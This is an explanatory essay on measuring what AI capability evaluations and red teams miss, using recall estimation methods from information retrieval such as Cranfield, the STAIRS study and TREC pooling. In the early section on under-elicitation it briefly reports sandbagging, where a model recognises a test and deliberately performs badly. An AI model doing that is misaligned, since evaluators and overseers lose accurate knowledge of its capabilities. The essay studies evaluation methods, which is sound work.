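# Evaluating capability elicitation when no one knows the full set of correct answers

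## What does it mean to miss a capability, and why can no one count what was missed?

Capability evaluation means testing AI models to find out what they can do. Developers test a new model before release, and government institutes and outside specialists often test it too. Much of this testing is for abilities that could cause harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. Companies and governments partly base major release decisions on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

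Evaluators who search a model for dangerous abilities or failures can check each one they find, but without a complete list, they cannot directly measure what share they found. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, had the same problem when document collections grew too large for anyone to read. They developed ways to estimate how much a search had missed, and statisticians and software testers developed other methods for estimating unseen species and undiscovered bugs. Whether these methods also work on AI models depends on what an evaluator is missing.

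### Evaluation, red teaming and elicitation

The simplest kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. In red teaming, people or an automated system act as an adversary and search the model for harmful or unwanted behaviour, changing their approach based on how it responds. A benchmark produces a score, while red teaming produces a list of failure modes, or distinct ways the model goes wrong, such as a wording that gets past its refusals or a planted web page that tricks it into leaking data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that red-teaming results can vary considerably with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use.

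Both kinds of test depend on capability elicitation, the effort to make a model show what it can do. A model that fails when simply asked a question may succeed with more help. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, several attempts from which the evaluator takes the best, and a scaffold, which is a program that leads the model through repeated steps. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the kind of task in question.

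The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), whose safety chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models, commits its signatories to minimise under-elicitation, which occurs when tests fail to show all of a model's ability. At a minimum, their evaluators must match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. This minimum is more modest and practical than finding everything, but it requires evaluators to know how skilled those people are.

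### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

When a model completes a task, the evaluator knows that it can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls a demonstrated capability a lower bound, since the model can do at least this much and possibly more. The success proves only that the model can do the tested task, and how far the ability carries over to another setting is often unclear. A single success is also weak evidence of how likely the model is to succeed on a typical attempt, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

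The proof also assumes that the verifier, the person or program that decides whether a result is real, has not made a mistake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) allows for mistakes by working with the odds that at least one elicitation method can get a given harmful output from a model. If a procedure with false-alarm probability ε reproduces the output, the finding multiplies those odds by 1/ε, so a false-alarm rate of one percent multiplies them by 100. If the output is very rare and the tests turn up nothing, the odds hardly change for any number of tests an evaluator could realistically run.

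When a model fails a task, either it cannot do the task or the evaluator did not bring the ability out. In an old cybersecurity case that Barnett and Thiergart retell, the first score greatly understated what the model could do. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw, on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a different scaffold, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several attempts.

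Most of the causes of a missed capability are mundane. An agent may be stopped by a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a badly built web form. Kapoor and colleagues class these as incidental failures, distinct from real gaps in capability. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* also lists missing tools, models that give up too early and answers in the wrong format, all of which a real user could fix. Barnett and Thiergart raise the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

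Refusals can look like inability too. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one test has 60 multiple-choice questions on biological know-how that people normally pick up only in the laboratory. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33 percent, or 90.00 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as a success. The expert baseline, which serves as a warning threshold, is 80 percent, so whether the model crosses it depends on how refusals are counted. The higher figure is a cautious upper limit on the effect of refusals, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong. It does not include any gains that better prompts or tools might have brought, and OpenAI describes its capability evaluations in general as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

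A failure is not evidence of hidden danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) states that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability exists. Many failures happen because the model cannot do the task, but the score looks the same when the model can do it and the evaluation did not elicit the capability.

Published research often ignores the distinction. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that about half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 2.2 percent of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. In their view, a capability claim that omits the elicitation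 method is really a claim about a testing configuration. They did not rerun the experiments, so nobody knows how many of the negative findings would hold up under better testing.

### Precision, recall and the missing total

Information retrieval has two standard measures for the quality of a search. Precision is the share of the returned candidates that are real:

precision = real items returned ÷ all candidates returned

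Recall is the share of the real items that the search returned:

recall = real items returned ÷ all real items that exist

Suppose an automated tool reports 25 suspected flaws in a program and a reviewer confirms 20 of them. Precision is 20 out of 25, or 80 percent, which the reviewer can work out by checking only the tool's output. Recall is 20 divided by the total number of flaws in the program. The reviewer sees the same 20 confirmed flaws whether the program has 20 flaws and the tool found them all, or it has 200 and the tool found a tenth.

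Checking one item can be easy because trying it shows whether it works. A prompt that makes a model give forbidden instructions will usually do so again when someone else tries it, and an exploit either opens the locked system or does not. To list all such prompts, an evaluator would have to know how the model responds to everything anyone could type. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10^94 different prompts of only 20 tokens, far too many to test. Verification can also take a lot of work, and Kapoor and colleagues note that judging open-ended work requires expertise and a lot of reviewers' time. Still, the work of verification grows with the number of candidates, whereas the work of making a complete list grows with the number of possibilities.

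Evaluators may be unable to fully search even the material they already have. The records of a long agent run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that no single pass of analysis, automated or otherwise, is sure to find every noteworthy behaviour or error. Their partial remedy is to publish the logs so that more people can look. More readers will probably find more, but they still won't know how much they missed.

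Evaluators also may not know what kind of capability to look for. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that discovers a type of security flaw no human has identified. Evaluators cannot fine-tune the model to show that skill because they have no examples to train it on, and they are unlikely to write a test for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* distinguishes the set of capabilities and behaviours relevant in a given context from the set that evaluation has adequately characterised. Evaluators can list the characterised set, but to calculate recall they would also need the size of the relevant set, which nobody can count directly.

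A benchmark has a known number of questions, but evaluators can't use that number to work out how much of a model's knowledge they missed. For example, a model that answers 54 of 60 questions on laboratory technique has not necessarily shown 90 percent of its dangerous knowledge.

### The unknown ceiling and the open set

People use "under-elicitation" for two different problems. In the first, the evaluator has a single task or a fixed set of tasks and doesn't know how high the score could go. In the second, the evaluator has a list of items from an open set, such as the vulnerabilities in a program or the failure modes of a model, and doesn't know how many are missing.

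The ceiling problem is easiest to see with computing budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests that gave AI agents increasingly large token budgets for the same tasks. About 8 percent of the tasks in the institute's suite of narrow cybersecurity challenges were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In The Last Ones, a longer simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million. The institute also estimates a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14.

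A score that is still rising when the compute budget runs out is a lower bound. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance kept rising with compute, with no plateau observed. In AISI's newer *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), however, every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Even then, the plateau applies only to one way of running the test. The paper notes that weak gains from extra compute may reflect a real limit or a protocol that fails to bring the capability out. A flat curve is therefore only one of the conditions for stating an upper limit.

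Retrieval methods estimate how many items a set contains when no one knows all of them. They start from lists of items already found and use the size of the lists, the overlap between them or a sample of what was left out. They can't be applied to a single score, because a score has no items to count. Evaluators can build an analogy by running several elicitation methods on the same 100 tasks and treating each task that any method solved as an item. That would show how much each method missed of what all of them together solved. It would not directly show whether the model could solve a task that every method failed on, or how well it might do on that task with a better method.

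The two problems are easy to confuse because a larger budget or a better scaffold often both raises the score on known tasks and lengthens the list of failure modes found, but they require different evidence. An evaluator can learn little from a plateau in the score about kinds of vulnerability the tasks didn't cover, and can't tell from a long list of failure modes how well the model could perform on any one task.

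### What counts as one item

Any count of an open set depends on rules that somebody has to choose. Kaur points out that the scoring rule defines what counts as harm, so a stricter judge who flags borderline answers will report a higher rate of harm for the same model. The measured rate also depends on the elicitation procedure, the threat model and the sampling method. Similarly, a total number of failure modes is meaningful only for a particular version of a model, with particular tools, against searchers with a stated level of skill and money. A weakness that only a well-funded state could bring out would be included in a total that assumes such searchers, but not in one that assumes searchers with fewer resources.

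Evaluators also need a rule for deciding when two findings are the same item. Suppose a trick for getting past a model's refusals works in English, in French and in a simple cipher. That is three items if each working prompt counts separately, but perhaps only one if the underlying weakness is what counts, and a single repair might remove it. Software testers face the same choice when one faulty line of code makes a program crash in ten places. Any estimate based on the counts depends on this rule. A very fine rule can make two teams appear to have found almost nothing in common, while a very coarse one can make their lists nearly identical.

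The example used to test the methods is an invented campaign in which two red teams examine the same version of a model. A reviewer checks their reports and applies one rule to decide which findings are the same. Team A found 40 failure modes and team B found 30. Twelve appear on both lists, so A alone found 28, B alone found 18, and together they found 58 distinct failure modes.

The model has at least 58 failure modes, so team A found at most 69 percent of them and team B at most 52 percent. If the model has 600, A found about 7 percent and B found 5 percent. All 58 findings are real, and they are consistent with a total of either 58 or 600.

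## How did search researchers measure recall without reading every document?

The first researchers to measure recall knew how many relevant documents there were because they kept their collections small enough to read. Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, ran the best-known of these tests in the 1960s. Cleverdon (1991), in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, recalled that he thought it vital to judge every document against every question, and did not think a large collection essential. He wrote to about 200 authors of recent research papers and asked each to state the problem behind the paper as a question. The works they had cited became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months screening the documents against 279 questions, which made about 390,000 pairs of question and document. Whoever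 had asked a question made the final decision on any document the students thought might be relevant to it.

After that, anyone could calculate the recall of a search on the Cranfield collection by division, but few had the resources to judge every document in a larger one. By the mid-1970s, commercial systems routinely searched hundreds of thousands of documents, while test collections were orders of magnitude smaller. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, attributes this gap largely to researchers' insistence on knowing the total number of relevant documents. Soboroff (2010), in *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*, considers complete judging infeasible beyond ten or twenty thousand documents.

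### The STAIRS study

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured how much of the relevant material a company's defence lawyers were getting from STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words and combinations of words. In the late 1970s the company was using STAIRS to defend a lawsuit over the construction of San Francisco's BART rail system. The database held just under 40,000 documents, or roughly 350,000 pages.

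Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into queries. The lawyer who made the request read the results, rated each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could send the paralegals back to search again. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she believed it had passed that level.

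To calculate recall, Blair and Maron had to estimate how many relevant documents the lawyers had missed. Randomly sampling the whole database did not help, because relevant documents were so rare. Blair (1996) later explained in *STAIRS Redux* that a typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents, a quarter to half a percent of the file. A random sample of 400 documents would contain one or two of them on average, including any that the lawyers already had. The researchers tried random sampling as a control and found no missed documents.

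They instead sampled where missed documents were likely to be. If a successful query had required the terms A, B, C and D, they looked at documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then at those with A, B and D but not C, and so on. They also widened the terms with synonyms. These sets did not overlap with one another or with the original results. The researchers gave random samples from them to the lawyers, who did not know that the documents came from outside their searches.

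Suppose a lawyer's search finds 40 relevant documents and the neighbouring sets hold 1,000 other documents. If the lawyer marks 16 as relevant in a random sample of 100 from those sets, the sets probably contain about 160 relevant documents. The estimated total is then 200, and recall is 40 out of 200, or 20 percent. Sampling error aside, this figure is a maximum, because relevant documents may also lie in the part of the file that nobody sampled.

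Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79 percent, while recall averaged 20 percent and ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 percent. The lawyers believed they had more than three quarters of the relevant documents, but they had at most about a fifth. Blair and Maron added that they themselves might have found less than half of the documents the lawyers missed.

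The lawyers knew the material, since they and the paralegals had personally selected the documents in the database over a year. But they saw only what their searches returned, and about four in five of those documents were relevant, so the results looked good. They could not predict the words other people had used. Documents about one accident called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and some of the writers involved referred only to "the subject of your last letter". For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents. The researchers spent a 40-hour week tracing one device through the files under five or six different names, and stopped because they ran out of time.

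Gerard Salton, a leading advocate of automatic text searching, accepted the measurements but disputed the conclusions drawn from them about STAIRS. *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (Salton, 1986) compares the STAIRS results with an evaluation of Medlars, a medical search service whose documents had been indexed by hand. Narrow Medlars searches had 19 percent recall and 80 percent precision, almost the same as STAIRS. Broad searches reached 89 percent recall but only 20 percent precision, and users had to go through 500 to 600 documents. The comparison is a good defence of the software, but it doesn't explain why experienced users who had asked for high recall thought they were getting it.

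Blair later pointed out that an evaluator who looks half-heartedly for missed documents will find few of them and report high recall. "A sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations," he wrote. An AI developer that estimates how much its own red team missed has the same incentive not to look hard. The STAIRS study, which did the job properly, took two researchers and six support staff six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

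### How pooling works

Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed a cheaper approach in 1975, which they called pooling. Assessors would read only the documents that several independent searches had retrieved. The idea had little effect until 1992, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started the Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, an annual event at which research groups test their search systems on the same material. Its standard procedure, which Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, and Sanderson both describe, goes as follows:

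1. The organisers send every group the same documents and a set of topics, usually 50. A topic is a written description of what someone wants to find.
2. Each group runs its system and returns a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for each topic. A list of this kind is called a run.
3. For each topic, the organisers take the top *k* documents from each run, merge them and remove duplicates. The result is the pool. TREC has usually set *k* at 100.
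4. An assessor, normally the person who wrote the topic, reads everything in the pool and marks each document as relevant or not. The documents are in order of their identification numbers, so the assessor can't see how highly any system ranked them.
5. The organisers score all the runs against these judgements, and count every document outside the pool as non-relevant.

A standard TREC collection has 800,000 to a million documents. Over TREC's first eight years, assessors read an average of 1,464 documents per topic, a fraction of one percent of the collection. Sanderson estimates that this still took about 75 person-days a year.

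Researchers still build collections by pooling. The pools for *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection for searching across languages, took between 25 and 100 documents from each contributing run. For *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian collection, four experts judged 20 candidates per query and could add relevant documents from outside the pool. They added few, which *NormasTCU* presents as a sign that pooling had picked out the most promising documents. But the experts may have missed relevant documents even though they knew the collection well, as the STAIRS lawyers did.

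### Why the rankings can be fair when the recall is wrong

Soboroff, who works at NIST, writes "Clearly it is not true" of the assumption that every document outside the pool is non-relevant. TREC's organisers could accept the error because they wanted to know which system was better, and they could do that without knowing the true number of relevant documents.

Suppose the pool for a topic contains P relevant documents, the whole collection contains R, and two systems found *a* and *b* of them.

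recall measured against the pool: *a*/P and *b*/P

true recall: *a*/R and *b*/R

Since R is at least as large as P, measuring recall against the pool overstates it by a factor of R/P. This factor is the same for both systems, so the ratio between their recall figures does not change. With P = 100, R = 300, *a* = 60 and *b* = 40, the systems appear to have recall of 60 and 40 percent when they really have 20 and 13 percent, but the first still found one and a half times as much as the second.

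This comparison is exact only if assessors have judged everything that both systems returned. At TREC they read the top 100 of a list of 1,000, so a system gets no credit for a relevant document at rank 300 unless another system ranked it in its top 100. A system built after the pool closed may have unjudged documents even at the top of its list. In both cases *a* is too low, and the comparison is fair only if the other systems lose about as much. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, therefore treats the absolute scores as meaningless and holds that bias in the judgements is much worse than incompleteness.

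Donna Harman, who led TREC, checked how incomplete the judgements were by having assessors read the documents ranked from 101 to 200. By Sanderson's account they found a further 11 percent of relevant documents in a sample from the second TREC and 21 percent in the third. In 1998 the computer scientist Justin Zobel looked at how the number of relevant documents, *n*, grew with the depth of the pool, *p*, and fitted the curve

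*n* = C*p*^s − 1

where C and s are constants. The fit was so close that he extended the curve beyond the data, and he projected that pools 500 deep would double the number found at a depth of 100. A system credited with 60 percent of the relevant documents in the smaller pool would then have had only about 30 percent of those in the larger one. Because a curve of this shape keeps rising, it also gives no final total.

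### The leave-out-uniques test

Zobel then asked whether the missing documents made the comparisons unfair. He couldn't test systems that did not yet exist, so he treated each existing run as if it were new. He removed from the judgements every relevant document that only that run had contributed, then scored the run again. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) call this the leave-out-uniques test in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*. If the score hardly changes, a new system of the same kind would probably have received a fair score without contributing to the pool.

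The average run lost 2.2 percent of its score on the TREC-3 collection and 0.5 percent on TREC-5. The score was 11-point average precision, which averages a system's precision at eleven levels of recall from 0 to 100 percent. The losses are relative, so a 2.2 percent loss turns a score of 0.300 into 0.293. Buckley and colleagues note that replacing the assessors can change scores by as much as this, and that researchers therefore considered such collections reusable. Zobel had found that the pools missed many relevant documents, but that this made little difference to which systems scored higher.

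Runs from the same group tend to return the same documents, so later researchers removed all of a group's unique finds at once. Soboroff reports that in this stricter test, the average loss on the TREC-8 collection was 0.78 percent. The largest loss for an automatic run was 3.85 percent, but one manual run, in which people helped with the search, lost 9.9 percent. People find documents that automatic systems miss, so a pool built without their runs would have undervalued their work.

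A collection can also fail the test. When TREC built its first large Arabic collection in 2001, only ten groups took part, and 9 of the 28 runs lost more than 10 percent. For 7 of the 25 topics, a single group found more than half of the known relevant documents, and no other group found those documents. The organisers mainly blamed the small number of groups and the differences between their techniques. A year later, nine groups with more mature systems produced a collection on which only one run lost more than 5 percent, so the number of groups can't be the whole explanation.

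Leaving out an existing run only mildly imitates the arrival of a new system. Büttcher and colleagues, whose work Sanderson describes, ran a harsher test by removing all the relevant documents that only manual runs had found, as if a much better kind of system had arrived later. The rankings of those runs changed somewhat. Search systems based on neural networks, which work very differently from those of the 1990s, later allowed a more direct test. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) ran three of them on the TREC-8 collection of 1999 and had the previously unjudged documents judged. Some were relevant, but most were not. For this collection at least, the old judgements still worked for evaluating methods developed long after the pool was made.

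If all the contributors work in much the same way, they will have few unique finds, and the scores will barely change no matter how many relevant documents they have all missed. The test did flag a later collection called AQUAINT, but only because the pool included one unusual run.

Another warning sign is a high share of relevant documents among those judged. In 2021, TREC's deep learning track had so many relevant results that the assessors ran out of time. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) gives the organisers' rule of thumb that the judgements for a query are complete enough if no more than 40 percent of them are positive. If assessors are still judging most of what they read to be relevant, there are probably more relevant documents to find. The rule isn't strict. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees describes a collection of COVID-19 research in which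 almost three quarters of the judged documents were relevant for some topics, and the results were still stable.

### Finding more with fewer judgements

Assessors spend most of their time on irrelevant documents. In 1998, Gordon Cormack and colleagues proposed two ways to save that time.

In move-to-front pooling, the assessor reads only part of the pool. Every system starts with the same priority. The assessor reads the highest-ranked unjudged document from the system with the highest priority, breaking ties at random. If the document is relevant, that system gets the maximum priority. If it isn't, the system's priority goes down. The assessor therefore stays with a system while it returns relevant documents and moves to another when it stops. According to Sanderson, Cormack's team could judge a tenth of the TREC pool this way and rank the systems almost exactly as judging the whole pool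 would.

Their other method, interactive searching and judging, does not use the submitted runs. Assessors search the collection themselves, trying one query after another and noting what they find, until they can find nothing more. A team judged one year's TREC topics this way in just over 13 person-days, while TREC took 75, and the team's judgements were of comparable quality. This method is the closest of all these to red teaming, but Buckley and colleagues point out that the judgements may favour whichever search system the assessors used.

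Favouring productive systems when choosing which documents to judge can make a comparison unfair. Voorhees tested a related method that does this, with an average budget of 300 judgements per topic. One topic had 324 known relevant documents, and one run had 98 of them in its top 100. The method repeatedly selected documents from that run, which alone supplied a third of the relevant documents in the final set. Some relevant documents found by other systems went unjudged and counted as errors. Voorhees concludes that collection builders should aim for an unbiased set of relevant documents, even if it is smaller, and adds that nobody knows how to guarantee such a set or prove that an existing one is unbiased.

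Red teams usually have the opposite aim. A developer that wants to repair its model should send people wherever they are finding the most failures. But if it also uses the resulting list of failures to compare elicitation methods, the methods it spent the most time on will look better than they are.

### Relative recall in the two-team campaign

Recall measured against a pool is a form of relative recall, which is the share that one search found of all the items found by any search. Blair warned that it is virtually certain to be higher than an estimate that includes a real search for the items everyone missed. He also showed that it can look impressive when the numbers are small. In one study of magazine articles, full-text searches found an average of 3.5 relevant documents and searches by assigned subject terms found 1.2. These are far apart as shares of a tiny pool, but if 50 or 60 relevant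 documents existed, both methods had missed nearly all of them.

In the invented campaign, the pool is the 58 failure modes that the two teams found between them, so the upper limits of 69 percent for A and 52 percent for B are their relative recall. The leave-out-uniques test for A removes the 28 failure modes that only A found, which leaves B's 30 in the pool. A found 12 of those, so its score falls to 40 percent.

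| Who contributed to the pool | Failure modes in the pool | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams | 58 | 69% | 52% |
| Team B only | 30 | 40% | 100% |
| Team A only | 40 | 100% | 30% |

The teams' ranking depends on which of them contributed to the pool. TREC's scores barely moved in this test because dozens of runs had retrieved many of the same documents. Here, 46 of the 58 failure modes were each found by only one team, so the pool is a poor basis for scoring any method that did not contribute to it. The 40 percent is the share of B's finds that A also made. It would equal A's true recall only if A was as good at finding B's kind of failure as at finding all the others.

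Suppose a third team examines the same model and reports 35 real failure modes, 15 of them already in the pool. Under TREC's rule, the other 20 would count as errors and the team would score 15/58, or 26 percent. A red-team reviewer can instead check the 20 and add them to the pool, which brings it to 78 and the new team's score to 35/78, or 45 percent. A's score then drops from 69 to 51 percent, even though A's list hasn't changed.

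## When does pooling hide the items that every method misses?

When systems miss different documents, a pool can include what one system missed because another found it. But systems that share a bias can all miss the same kind of document, and comparing them with one another won't reveal the problem. TREC's organisers found such a gap in 2005, in a collection they had expected to be good.

### One unusual run

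The AQUAINT collection contains 1,033,461 newswire articles. NIST reused 50 topics from an older collection about half that size, choosing ones on which earlier systems had done badly. It formed the pool from the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs, which Buckley and colleagues describe as more diverse than usual. Some runs involved people working with the search system, and several used the judgements from the older collection. NIST's experience suggested that such a mixture would bring in every type of relevant document.

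Most systems started from the words of the topic. Chris Buckley's run, submitted for the company Sabir Research, instead started from the 250 terms that occurred most often in the documents already judged relevant in the older collection. His system adjusted the terms' weights to perform as well as possible on that collection, then searched AQUAINT with them. The run's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are ranked nearer the top, was 0.266, slightly above the median.

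Yet the run put 2,750 documents into the pool, and about 405 of them were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. No run in the history of TREC's main collections had a higher ratio. Earlier runs with many unique finds had usually been among the best of their year and had a person filtering the results. This run was not among the best, and no one filtered its results. Buckley and colleagues applied the leave-out-uniques test, which rescores a run without counting the relevant documents that only it found. The run lost almost a quarter of its score and fell to 0.202. The best run in the pool lost 12 percent, and no other run lost more than 8 percent.

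### How one kind of document fills a pool

To find out what the other 49 runs had missed, Buckley and colleagues measured how often the words in a topic's title occur in a set of documents. For each title word, they calculated the share of the documents that contain it, and then averaged over the words:

titlestat = (1 ÷ number of title words) × Σ (documents containing the word ÷ documents in the set)

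The divisor for each word is the number of documents in the set or the number in the whole collection that contain the word, whichever is smaller. Suppose a title has two words, and 90 of 100 relevant documents contain the first and 50 contain the second. The value is (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.7. It would be 1 if all 100 documents contained both words.

Averaged over the 50 topics, the value for the relevant documents was 0.588 in the older collection and 0.719 in AQUAINT, and it was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of them. Both collections were mostly news and used the same topics, so relevant articles should have repeated the title words about equally often. Different assessors judged the two collections, but Buckley and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the difference. They concluded that AQUAINT also held many relevant articles that contained few title words and were never seen by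 an assessor. Buckley's run supports this conclusion. The value was 0.388 for all the documents it retrieved, compared with an average of 0.600 for the other runs, and 0.530 for the documents that only it found.

It was reasonable for the other systems to rank documents containing the query's words first. But a larger collection has more such documents, and if the pool depth stays the same, they take up more of the pool. Suppose every system ranks the same 40 documents full of query words ahead of everything else. A pool 55 deep includes those 40 and each system's next 15. In a similar collection twice the size, 80 such documents come first, and the pool ends before reaching any others. Voorhees, in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, describes these documents as a swell at the top of the ranking that the cut-off has to get past.

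By rank 55, the share of title words and the chance of finding a relevant document had both dropped steeply in the older collection but were still high in AQUAINT. Assessors judged 17.4 percent of the AQUAINT pool relevant, compared with 5.5 percent of the older collection's pool. The bias also affected topics with few relevant documents. How deep a pool must be therefore depends on the size of the collection. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of TREC's collection of COVID-19 research, concedes that nobody knows how to tell, without judging more documents, whether a pool is too shallow.

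### Why the larger collections looked sound

In 2004 and 2005, TREC also built collections from 25 million web pages. The organisers expected pooling to fail at that size and were perplexed when it seemed to work. In the leave-out-uniques test on the 2005 collection, runs lost an average of 3.9 percent of their score, close to the 3.2 percent for AQUAINT. The 2004 figure was 9.6 percent, but scores that year were so low that small differences became large percentages.

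The title-word values were 0.889 and 0.898, so an average title word occurred in nearly 90% of relevant pages. Even among pages ranked 1,000th, the value was about 0.68. Most runs used only the topic's title as their query, and the track required such runs. Leaving out any one of them changed little because the others retrieved the same kind of page. No run resembled Buckley's, so the evidence that relevant pages were missing is only circumstantial.

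A high title-word value does not prove that relevant pages are missing. The value was 0.850 for a collection of 250,000 web pages from 1999. Buckley and colleagues built a run for that collection in the same way as the unusual one and judged its first 15 unjudged pages for each topic. They found less than one new relevant page per topic. This is better evidence than the leave-out-uniques test can give, because the new run did not share the other systems' bias toward title words.

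Organisers still rely on leaving out contributors to test a pool. The *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes two such tests for a track on searching across languages, one leaving out a run at a time and the other a team at a time. The organisers expect no problems with reuse. The top-ranked runs all used a large generative model to reorder their results. The pool also included older statistical methods, which helps, but neither test can reveal a document that every contributor ranked too low to enter the pool.

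### Four remedies

Buckley and colleagues proposed choosing narrow topics with few relevant documents, so that the pool has room for all of them. They warned that the results would then apply only to narrow searches. AQUAINT's bias had also appeared even on such topics.

TREC's deep learning track moved to a much larger collection in 2021, and for 40 of the 57 topics more than half of what the assessors judged was relevant. *Too many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) concluded that the collection was not reusable, and that the existing quality checks also fail in this situation because they depend on the systems' scores. NIST now discourages researchers from using the collection, according to *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025). The next year, the organisers chose queries they expected to be harder and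 discarded any for which at least half of the first passages judged were relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* reports that 76 of 250 candidate queries made it into the collection. A red team that discarded test areas by the same rule would drop the ones where its model fails most often.

Another remedy is to look deeper into the rankings without judging more documents. Move-to-front pooling, which favours systems that keep returning relevant documents, would have found 79 percent of the relevant documents while judging 48 percent of the non-relevant ones. The judgments saved would let assessors reach about rank 200, which is still too shallow for 25 million pages. In 2017 TREC used a related method to build a collection of 1.8 million news articles. *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques* (Voorhees, 2018) reports that a large percentage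 of the known relevant documents were each retrieved by only one team, and that the collection was less reusable than hoped. Buckley and colleagues considered sampling from deep in the rankings more promising, but they left open how to design the sample.

They also wanted organisers to recruit more varied methods. Variety had exposed the bias in AQUAINT but had not prevented it. Their most radical idea was to discard judgements until a fair subset remained, but they admitted that nobody knew how to choose that subset.

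A biased collection still allows fair comparisons between the systems that contributed to the pool. The bias can only lower a new method's score, so a new method that beats the old results really is better. However, a good new method can appear to bring no improvement.

### Do old judgements work for new systems?

Neural search systems can match a query to a document that uses different words, so pools built from traditional runs seemed likely to treat them unfairly. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, using runs from 2019. They pooled the top ten results from each of half the traditional runs and compared the resulting ranking of neural systems with the ranking from the full pool. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are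 unrelated. On the track's main score for document search, tau averaged 0.68 with these pools and 0.84 with pools built from other neural runs.

These pools were very small, since only 11 traditional runs existed. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* attributes the poor result to their shallowness. It examines the TREC-8 pool, which took the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs, some of them produced by skilled people. Three neural systems, two newer word-matching runs and 52 old runs that had never been pooled added 3,842 unjudged documents, and assessors judged 158 of them relevant. No run gained more than 23 of these, and tau between the old and new rankings was above 0.99. The neural systems were not a very demanding test, though, because nobody had adapted them to this collection and two of the three scored below a standard word-matching method.

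A second experiment with the same data is more worrying for anyone who wants to find every relevant document. It removed the 1,131 relevant documents that only manual runs had contributed, then added back any that the new pools contained. The new pools recovered fewer than 100. About a fifth of the known relevant documents were still missing, yet tau between the rankings was 0.98. If TREC had built the collection without manual runs, a check with neural systems twenty years later would have found less than a tenth of the documents missing as a result.

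Even a collection that passes every check can be unfair to new systems. Voorhees calls TREC's COVID-19 collection excellent by all the diagnostic tests available. For *BEIR* (2021), a comparison of ten search systems on many datasets, researchers judged 980 results that the COVID-19 assessors had never seen. The score of one neural system, ANCE, rose from 0.654 to 0.735, while that of BM25, the standard word-matching method, rose only from 0.656 to 0.668. This turned a near tie into a clear lead for ANCE. New systems don't always benefit this much. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) reports that BM25 stayed ahead of neural systems on a collection of arguments after researchers had judged the previously unjudged results.

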